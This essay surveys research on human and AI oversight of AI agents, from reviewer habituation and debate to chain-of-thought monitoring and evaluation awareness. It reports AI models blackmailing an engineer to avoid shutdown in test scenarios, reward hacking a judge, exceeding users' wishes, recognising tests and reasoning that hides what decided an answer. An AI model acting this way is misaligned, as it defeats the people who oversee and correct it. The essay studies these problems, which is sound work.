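In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 reviewers of open-source software through 11,429 reviews of changes proposed by AI agents. The average reviewer approved 30.5 per cent of the changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.6 per cent in the second half. Comments per review fell from 1.01 in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Over the same period, approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

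Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because reviewers wrote less as they approved more. But reviewers comment largely on problems, so better code would also get fewer comments. Developers updated all four main agents in the study during 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. The median time reviewers took to respond also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that delay was probably time in a queue, so it is a poor measure of how long anyone spent looking at the code.

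### What happens when reviewers get less time

The software study cannot easily separate the effects of experience, workload and better code. A natural experiment at the US patent office separates such effects better, and it is the original source of Naito's evidence that less time weakens review. Frakes and Wasserman's *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* tracked individual examiners through their careers, using more than a million applications that the office decided between 2002 and 2012.

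When a patent examiner moves up a pay grade, the office usually cuts the time it allows for each application by 10 to 15 per cent. From the lowest grade in the study to the highest, the time falls by about half. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that this reduction raises the share of applications an examiner grants by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points, after controlling for years of experience. Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions. They also made fewer obviousness rejections, which take particularly long because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents.

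The extra patents seem to have been weaker. After these promotions, inventors who had received a US patent were less likely to get one for the same invention in Europe or Japan, where the patent offices have similar standards but spend more on each application.

The lack of time probably caused the change. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners don't get better ones. Some pay rises leave the time allowance unchanged, which helps to separate the effects of time and promotion. In some of the analyses, experience alone seemed to make examiners stricter, while each cut in time led to a jump in grants.

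The examiners erred mostly towards granting patents because the law requires them to grant a patent unless they can give a reason to refuse it, so an incomplete search tends to end in a grant. An ambulance service would create the same bias if every dispatch went ahead unless the supervisor could explain what was wrong with it. However, a patent examiner spends 19 hours on an average application, so the effect may not be the same size for a supervisor whose time is cut from four minutes to two.

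### Many agents and few reviewers

Human oversight reaches its limit when machines produce more work but people have no more attention to give it. At Anthropic, for example, Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase as of November 2026, according to company figures quoted in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that agents working interactively with staff put in six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

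Reviewing involves more than reading, so properly reviewing all this output would take even longer. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the agents spend more time waiting for people than working. Some of that waiting may be useful, since an agent waiting for a decision isn't doing anything that needs review. But it also puts pressure on employees to answer quickly. Wilmers and colleagues report that employees now spend time building tools to keep track of their agents, so supervision still takes work, but the work has changed.

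Agents that work together are also harder to supervise, because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of agents. Five agents form 10 pairs, and 20 agents form 190. Suppose the ambulance dispatcher exchanges messages with a hospital's AI agent, which reports that four beds are free. The report refers to beds that will be free by midnight, but the dispatcher sends four patients at once. Each agent's log looks reasonable, so a supervisor would find the mistake only by comparing the two logs.

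One possible failure of multi-agent systems is that they overwhelm oversight before people can intervene, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). The report also stresses that an organisation has less control when its agents deal with another organisation's agents. The ambulance service could switch off its own dispatch agent, but it would have to ask the hospital to correct the other agent. The report provides a framework for thinking about these failures but does not estimate how common they are.

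### From alarm to response

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* also describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which an automatic monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began to review it three minutes later, but the company didn't stop the run for another two and a half hours.

Most of the delay therefore came after somebody started to look. The staff may have needed that time to understand the behaviour, find the right person to authorise a stop, or avoid destroying other work. A faster monitor would have saved at most 15 minutes. Even the first 18 minutes would have been too long for the man who fell, because the distant ambulance reached him after 14.

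Delays could grow much longer if many alarms arrived together. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week. After automatic filtering, people review about 50 of them, almost always within a week of the activity. If a single incident produced 5,000 flags that all needed human review, clearing them at that rate would take 100 weeks. Staff may be able to review more than 50 a week, and would presumably work faster in an emergency, but even at 500 a week they would need ten weeks to clear them all.

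### Where supervision works

People sometimes stop agents from doing harm. Anthropic tested its automatic check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Some came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so those employees were evidently paying attention. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and accepts that someone who carefully checks every action may do better than the automatic check.

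Software reviewers didn't approve everything either. Even in the latest tenth of the reviews that Yu and colleagues studied, they approved only 42.4 per cent, and 28 per cent of reviewers approved less often over time. They were reviewing finished changes to projects they knew, and could usually leave a review until they had time. The Claude Code testers, by contrast, had to answer a stream of small requests in the middle of another task.

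The difference suggests that the design of the task matters at least as much as the person's diligence. A supervisor might do little good by approving each of 6,000 ambulance movements, but she might well notice that the plan for Friday night leaves one district without cover. But the studies didn't directly compare these ways of working, and the people who reviewed software may have been more skilled or motivated than the testers.

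### Catching errors and judging values

None of these studies asked people whether an agent's decision was morally acceptable. They mostly measured whether people noticed that something was wrong.

| Evidence | What people had to judge | Was there a correct answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Flight simulation | Whether a problem had occurred | Yes |
| Claude Code testers | Whether to allow a dangerous command | Yes |
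| Software reviewers | Whether a change was good enough | Often |
| Patent examiners | Whether an invention met the legal standard | Usually, with some room for judgement |

When supervisors fail to catch errors, it is a bad sign for ethical oversight, because a supervisor who doesn't read a request can't judge it morally either. Catching errors is weaker evidence that they can make moral judgements. A tester only has to recognise that a command would delete important files to refuse it, but a supervisor deciding whether the man who fell should have waited has to weigh his need against other people's. She could be excellent at spotting faulty data and still have no settled view on whether he should have waited.

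People may pay more attention when lives are at stake, which would make the testers a poor guide, but the history of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, gives reason to doubt this. According to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, the machine often paused because of minor faults, and its operators got used to pressing a key to continue. When software errors led to massive overdoses, they pressed it as usual. Six patients received overdoses, and three died. The operators knew that radiation was dangerous, but they had come to give the pauses very little weight.

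The closest evidence on value judgements comes from an experiment in which neither option was wrong. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to use Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The specialists made four decisions about method, then recommended whether to expand the programme or end it. One decision was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). That choice is partly about what the programme should achieve, so it resembles an ethical judgement more than an error check does.

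For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, but the specialists didn't know this. The agent had to make an honest case for its option and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. On the four decisions about method, the specialists chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The agent's preference also strongly affected whether the specialists abandoned a position they had already taken.

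The agent's preference had a less certain effect on the final recommendation. It shifted the specialists' choice by 17 percentage points, but a difference that large would turn up by chance about 7 times in 100. In an exploratory analysis, however, the coin flips together correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one.

More than half of the specialists rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated points the agent had made, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Asking supervisors whether they exercised independent judgement might therefore reveal very little about whether they did.

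Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the specialists had little reason to resist a good argument. They might have resisted more if the programme had been real. The sample was also small, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Even so, an effect this large on the decisions about method is hard to attribute to chance.

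If supervisors respond to moral trade-offs in the same way, the content gap could seem to close because the supervisor has adopted the machine's weighting of the trade-off. She would agree with the decision to make the man wait, and give good reasons for it, but might have agreed just as readily if the dispatcher had argued for sending the near ambulance. A city could check this with a training exercise in which half its supervisors get a dispatcher that argues for protecting the district's cover and half get one that argues for helping the caller. It would then compare how many in each group wanted to send the near ambulance.

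## Experiments in which machines help people evaluate machines

The specialists who evaluated the farming programme heard from only one AI agent, which argued for one option. If a second agent had argued for the other option, the specialists might have noticed that both were defensible. This would have been assisted evaluation, in which a person evaluates a machine with the help of other machines, explanations or automatic checkers. An ambulance supervisor can't review 6,000 decisions a day or work out alone what the hospital data implied, but another AI system could perhaps do part of that work.

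The simplest aid is a summary. If summaries cut each review from four minutes to one, the city could cover every decision with 13 reviewers instead of 50. This would increase throughput, which is one side of the timing gap. But the system that writes the summary also selects what to leave out. If it omits the man's blood thinners, the supervisor can't tell that anything is missing, so she now depends on two opaque systems instead of one.

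*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies, involving Microsoft Research, of how people check an agent's work. When the screen listed the agent's steps with summaries in between, participants missed small errors that had a large effect. With a new display that set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. A supervisor would welcome the extra speed, but the extra confidence might make her less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

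### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Each debater has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, so the debate may reveal things the judge couldn't have found alone.

Debate therefore mainly helps with the knowledge gap. In the ambulance case, one system might argue for holding back the nearby ambulance on the grounds that a crash on the motorway was likely. The other might reply that the traffic feed behind this forecast had stopped updating an hour earlier. The supervisor might never have thought to check the feed, but she can easily look at its time stamp.

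Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate and related methods on 507 people. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology. About half the participants started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one. In one group, participants chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Another group heard from a single AI adviser, which the researchers assigned to argue for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

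| Judge | Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| People | Single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

The improvement for people was statistically significant but modest. The percentages mean that 38 of 92 judges were right before the debate and 53 after it, so more than four in ten were still wrong. The group with a single adviser ended about nine points lower, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance in groups this small. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, where debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9 per cent and a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 per cent.

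These comparisons also overstate the benefit of debate, because an adviser that has to defend false statements is much worse than a good model giving its own answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used a more demanding baseline, in which people consulted a strong model that could argue for its own answer. In two studies, none of the aids tested did better overall than this baseline. The paper also reports no known published test in which any such method had beaten a modern leading model used in this way.

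Debate works only if the judge can recognise the better argument. The original proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, but some of Carro and colleagues' results cast doubt on this. They had panels of three AI judges discuss each debate. When all three were copies of one model, a judge that was alone in holding the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, while a judge that was alone in holding the wrong answer corrected it 17.7 per cent of the time. The pattern reversed when the panel contained different models.

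For human judges, combining separate votes worked better than discussion. When the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Groups that discussed the debate gained nothing further from doing so. A city that used debates to review disputed dispatches might therefore benefit from having three supervisors vote before they confer.

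Debate is too slow for most live decisions and suits an inquiry better. Six turns of 100 words take about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, and the nearer ambulance was only six minutes from the man who fell.

These experiments also used pairs of statements in which one was true. But two debaters could agree on every fact about the man's call and still disagree about whether he should have waited. Debate might still help with the content gap, because the supervisor would hear the best case against the machine's weighting. However, researchers would have no answer key to check whether her final verdict was any better.

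### AI critics

A critic looks for faults in another system's work and reports them to a judge, who considers both the work and the criticism. The critic doesn't have to defend a rival answer. In ambulance dispatch, a critic could search for a better plan than the machine's, and the supervisor would only have to compare the two. If the critic interrupted her only when it found a better plan, it could narrow the timing gap as well as the knowledge gap.

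In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google DeepMind, tested a critic during training, with a weaker AI model as the judge. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems. In the basic version, a smaller model read each solution and voted eight times on whether the answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour.

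In the other version, the model being trained also played a critic, and the critic's reward was the remaining share of the votes. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was getting better at persuading the judge. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. The critic recovered about 45 per cent of the possible improvement. The two-point gain is small, but keeping the judge reliable is more useful, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

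The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every case, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which also made it harder for the critic to explain a subtle fault. A critic of ambulance dispatches trained to get its objections upheld could similarly learn what persuades supervisors, whether or not the dispatch was bad.

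AI critics seem most clearly useful for checks that people find tedious. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for examining a paper's computer code and finding discrepancies. One scientist thought the human reviewers were very good and that the AI surpassed them only in this respect.

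Reading the same AI criticism may also make people's opinions more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a trial in which four people rated a paper after reading the same AI criticism. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial of four people can't establish much, but if a city's supervisors all read the same criticism of a dispatch, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looked.

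The same idea can protect people from persuasion during a conversation. *LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes a second model that monitors a person's conversation with an AI system and can privately warn the person. For example, a warden could alert the supervisor that the dispatcher had mentioned only the reasons for holding the vehicle back.

### Explanations shown to the reviewer

The most direct way to address the content gap is to ask the machine for its reasons. Researchers have tested whether these explanations improve a reviewer's judgement and whether they are true.

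Seeing a machine's answers can mislead people as easily as it helps them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. When people could see the model's top two answers, they did much better on the 46 questions it got right, but not meaningfully better on the 76 it got wrong. This imbalance didn't appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. The supervisor might therefore do better if the system asked her whether the man sounded confused than if it told her that his fall was minor.

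The content of an explanation also matters. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked factual claims with an AI system that extracted the relevant evidence and explained how it supported the verdict. They relied on wrong advice no more than people who got no explanation. Earlier studies found that general summaries could lead people to wrong conclusions. An explanation that quotes the caller's words may be easier to challenge than one that only calls him stable, although a system could still quote him selectively.

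### Are the explanations true?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the model's actual reasons. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure this by asking whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. A model first answers a question and explains its answer. A second model then predicts how the first will answer a similar question, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. If A is the accuracy of the predictions without explanations and B is their accuracy with them, the score is

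(B − A) / (1 − A)

If the observer predicts 70 per cent of the dispatcher's choices correctly without its explanations and 79 per cent with them, the explanations have removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the score is 0.3. A score of 1 would mean that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score would mean that they made the predictions less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. All the models' explanations were informative, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37. They also helped more than explanations written by other models, including stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This suggests that models have some knowledge of their own workings that outside observers lack, and is evidence against the view that their explanations are simply made up.

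Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. One came from a moral dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

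This is a clear example of an acceptable explanation hiding a content gap. Most people would recognise a reluctance to intervene as a moral reason, but the model no longer applied it when the victims' sex changed. A supervisor who saw only the first case would have had no reason to worry. To find out whether the dispatcher was doing the same thing with callers' dialects, she would have to change the dialect and keep the facts the same.

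*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical about such explanations. A model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice, and asking for an explanation may change the answer. The prediction test partly meets this objection, because it measures how useful explanations are over thousands of cases. However, the man who fell wants to know why he waited, and he can't learn from an average whether his explanation was one of the misleading ones.

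### Reading the machine's reasoning

A person or another AI system can check a reasoning model's written steps, called its chain of thought, for signs of trouble. If the dispatcher wrote "the caller sounds calm, so he can wait", a supervisor could object to the inference before anyone was harmed. An AI monitor could read the text almost immediately, so this method could in principle help with all three gaps.

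A monitor, whether a person or a program, reads the text a model writes rather than its internal computation. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that the link from computation to text and the link from text to monitor each need their own evidence. Even a text that faithfully reflects the computation may be too long or technical for a monitor to spot the problem. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In the incident with Mythos 5, anyone could read the reasoning, but it made the attacks look justified.

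The UK AI Security Institute now tracks these properties when it tests models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of them are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One test measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

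This matters because a model that needs written steps to solve a problem has to write out much of its reasoning, while a model that doesn't need them may leave out the part that decided its answer. Choosing between two ambulances could well be easier than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a short, sensible text from the dispatcher might explain little of how it chose. Longer tasks, such as planning cover for a whole weekend, would probably still leave more written reasoning to check.

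In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI also expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. They base this on two indirect measures that they call imperfect. More encouragingly, Mayne and colleagues' prediction test gave similar results when they used models' reasoning texts instead of their explanations.

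A city would find it hard to compare companies on how faithful their models' stated reasoning is. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure and report them differently.

### Why a computer can check a proof

In mathematics, people can be certain about a machine's work without following it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line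 every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years.

The next day, volunteers who develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared the proof correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- Experts had carefully examined the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
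- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof as valid.

Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one of the independent checkers accepted the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. Lean has been available since 2013, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean reduces the need for mathematicians to check their work repeatedly by hand.

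The knowledge gap remained, since the two communities were still looking forward to work that would explain the proof's new ideas. People could still be certain that the proof was correct, because mathematicians had agreed beforehand on what counts as a valid step, and their rules are exact enough for a program to apply. Only the first check required people to judge meaning, and they had to examine the statement rather than the 17 million lines that prove it.

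Ethics has no such standard. To certify that an ambulance dispatch was acceptable, somebody would have to write down exactly what makes one acceptable, and supervisors who disagree about the man who fell would disagree about that too. The other three checks can't repair a mistake in the first, because even a flawless proof that a dispatch satisfied a bad rule would not make the dispatch good.

This kind of checking works where people can agree on an exact rule. A city might decide that no high-priority caller may wait while a suitable ambulance is free within eight minutes' drive. A program could check all 6,000 daily decisions against this rule, so checking for that one requirement would keep pace with the system's decisions. People would still have to choose the eight-minute limit and define "suitable". The program would also take each call's priority as given, so if the system had wrongly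 given the man's call a low priority, his wait would pass the check.

Some rules are nearly exact but still need human judgement. For example, the city could require that a call's priority stay the same when a caller reports the same facts in a different dialect. A computer can easily compare the two priorities, but a person has to decide whether the two calls report the same facts.

### Models that notice the test

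Where no exact rule exists, people have to rely heavily on testing, and language models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one UK government test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated.

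That figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result. It also doesn't show how well the model can tell tests from real use, since a model that suspected a test everywhere would score highly too. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability directly by asking 12 models to tell 413 records of evaluations from 333 records of real use. For a randomly chosen pair with one record of each kind, the models rated the evaluation as more test-like about 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In each company's family of models, the newest did best.

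A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so Li and colleagues treat the number of mentions as a lower bound on awareness of being tested.

Test results are weaker evidence if the machine can recognise the test. Suppose the city gives its dispatcher 1,000 simulated calls and finds no unfair decisions. If the simulated calls are representative of real calls and the dispatcher treats both in the same way, the city can be about 95 per cent confident that the dispatcher is unfair in fewer than 3 of every 1,000 cases. If the dispatcher can recognise the simulation, the result is equally consistent with a machine that is always fair and one that is fair only in tests, and another 10,000 simulated calls wouldn't help the city tell which it has.

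A test could make a machine look better or worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave well because it classifies the situation as an assessment, or badly because it classifies it as a simulation with no real consequences.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models that mention being tested often behave more safely, and that altering their awareness can change what they do. But Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that such remarks had little effect on how reasoning models behaved. The effect probably varies between models and tasks, so a city can't assume that awareness is harmless in its own system because it was harmless in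 another.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable. Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates AI systems, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to deal with models recognising tests. Developers can also combine several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that actively look for failures. The ambulance service has an advantage because it can compare simulated results with its records of real calls.

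### Who evaluates the evaluator?

Every kind of AI assistance faces a regress objection. Suppose the supervisor uses an AI critic because she can't tell whether the dispatcher's decisions are sound. If the critic is also a language model, she can't tell whether its criticisms are sound either. She could ask a third model to check the critic, but then she would have to trust that model. Eventually she relies on a machine she hasn't evaluated, so the assistance seems to shift the oversight problem to another machine without solving it.

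monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents working inside AI companies, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. A monitor built this way may share the agent's weaknesses.

AI reviewers can also become complacent. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked financial summaries that another AI had drafted. The reviewer could look up the original figures one line at a time, and nine look-ups covered them all. Telling it that the drafts had an error rate of 3 per cent reduced its checking by about seven look-ups and raised the rate at which errors escaped by 17.5 percentage points. This happened even though its instructions also told it to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified. Fatigue might explain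 such a result in a person but can't explain it here, though the consequence is much the same.

Longer chains of oversight don't obviously solve the problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier work by Engels and colleagues, who studied nested oversight using four games. Debate had the highest success rate, but success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

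One reply is that the regress of checkers can end in something people already accept. Two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. Mathematicians who trust set theory therefore don't need another checker for these two. The reply is convincing for exact rules, but it doesn't help with an AI critic that gives opinions about fairness.

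Another reply is that people can judge an evaluator by its results, without understanding how it works. The city could secretly add 200 dispatches with known faults to the critic's workload and count how many it catches. If it catches 180, the supervisor has a useful estimate of how reliably it catches faults of that kind. She must also count how often it objects to good dispatches, since a critic that objected to everything would catch all 200. But the test covers only faults that somebody thought of, and the critic might recognise the planted cases. For moral faults, people would first have to agree on which dispatches were wrong.

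Independent evaluators can also catch one another's mistakes. If three critics are each right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80 per cent when they all make the same errors. Carro and colleagues' results suggest that using different models matters more than adding judges. Increasing panels of AI judges from three to seven didn't improve their accuracy. After reading a debate, seven-member panels of different models improved from 58 to 64 per cent through discussion, while panels made up of copies of one model did slightly worse. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose placing independent human evaluators inside a developer to test specific claims, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of its agents.

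Defenders of assisted evaluation can also point out that human institutions face the same regress. Auditors check companies, regulators check auditors, and courts can review regulators, but nobody checks the whole chain from outside. People accept this because the evaluators have different interests and each can expose another's failures. This comparison rebuts the claim that assisted evaluation is impossible in principle, but it supports relying on a particular set of AI critics only if they are similarly independent. A city that bought its dispatcher and critic from the same company would have little reason to assume that independence.

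## Judging beforehand, slowing the machine and reviewing afterwards

Even with good AI critics, a supervisor has very little time to judge a dispatch while it is happening. City officials can instead set the dispatcher's purposes and limits before it takes its first call, make it wait at certain points so people have time to judge, or review its decisions later and change how it works.

### Deciding before anyone calls

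Before deployment, the city can choose a purpose, such as saving as many lives as possible. It can also set limits, such as a maximum wait for callers, and rules, such as never lowering a caller's priority because of dialect. This would partly meet Wiener's demand that people be sure of a machine's purpose before they start it.

The main objection to judging beforehand is that designers don't yet know the facts of the situations they are deciding about, a problem called the design-time knowledge gap. A human driver can see the road when making moral decisions, but the engineers of a self-driving car have to make those decisions months earlier, when they can foresee only some of the situations the car will meet.

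Some of the missing facts are about other people. If a pedestrian might jump left, jump right or stand still, engineers can't say in advance which way the car should swerve. They can't fully predict the car either. Computers often slow down when they get hot, so a car may recognise an object on a cool evening that it would misjudge on a hot afternoon. Even paint colour, which few designers would consider a moral choice, might make one car safer than another with identical software, because pedestrians notice bright yellow sooner than pale grey.

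This objection is strong against programming answers to a list of dilemmas, because a real machine never has information as certain as the facts given in a dilemma. It is weaker against general settings such as Γ, the weight on future shortages, which applies whatever calls come in.

General settings can still fail in conditions nobody imagined. A seemingly prudent rule, such as keeping one ambulance in every district, would fail if a factory exploded and the injured needed every ambulance in the city. Officials could find some of these failures by testing the system with staff, revising it and testing it again, but some combinations of events will occur for the first time when the system is already in use.

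### Teaching judgement instead of listing cases

Instructors teach a trainee dispatcher what the service is for and why it has its rules, then expect her to handle emergencies they never mentioned. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic could train its model Claude in a similar way.

The researchers used fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could protect itself or reach its goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, did the wrong thing 22 per cent of the time. They then gave copies of the model different kinds of extra training. The amounts of text in the table are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

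| Extra training | Amount of text | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises people about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

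The advice conversations are the best evidence against the design-time objection because they didn't resemble the test. In them, the person faced the dilemma and the AI only had to give a thoughtful answer. Training on these conversations also led to better results on a broader automatic assessment than training on scenarios like the test's. The quality of the reasoning mattered a lot. One preparation step had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the model made the wrong choice 19 per cent of the time.

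Training on cases like the test also makes the test less informative. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than later models. If a city trained its dispatcher on the same kind of simulated calls it used for inspections, a clean inspection would be weak evidence that the dispatcher handles real calls well.

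OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. It describes training a model on documents that portray AI as well or badly behaved, before the training that teaches it to reason. The documents about badly behaved AI made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after the reasoning training. In more realistic tests, the two kinds of document led to similar scores.

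Kutasov and colleagues had found that their improvements survived further training. But that training consisted of exercises in avoiding harm, which were likely to reinforce good behaviour, so OpenAI's test was probably harder. The content of the documents may also matter. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values they were meant to have. They found that two models could learn different values from identical later training if their documents had differed.

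Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The December 2026 update came from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models.

A city could therefore reasonably prefer a dispatcher with good general training, but it should still set fixed limits on what the dispatcher may do. The system's name might also matter. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, perhaps because it then imitated AIs in fiction.

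### Pausing the machine

Financial markets have the longest experience of deliberately slowing machines. A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading automatically when prices move too far. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below its previous close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. At 20 per cent, trading ends for the day. Individual shares have their own limits and usually pause for five minutes. A 15-minute halt gives traders time to check whether a rumour is true, unlike the pause of May 2010, which lasted five seconds.

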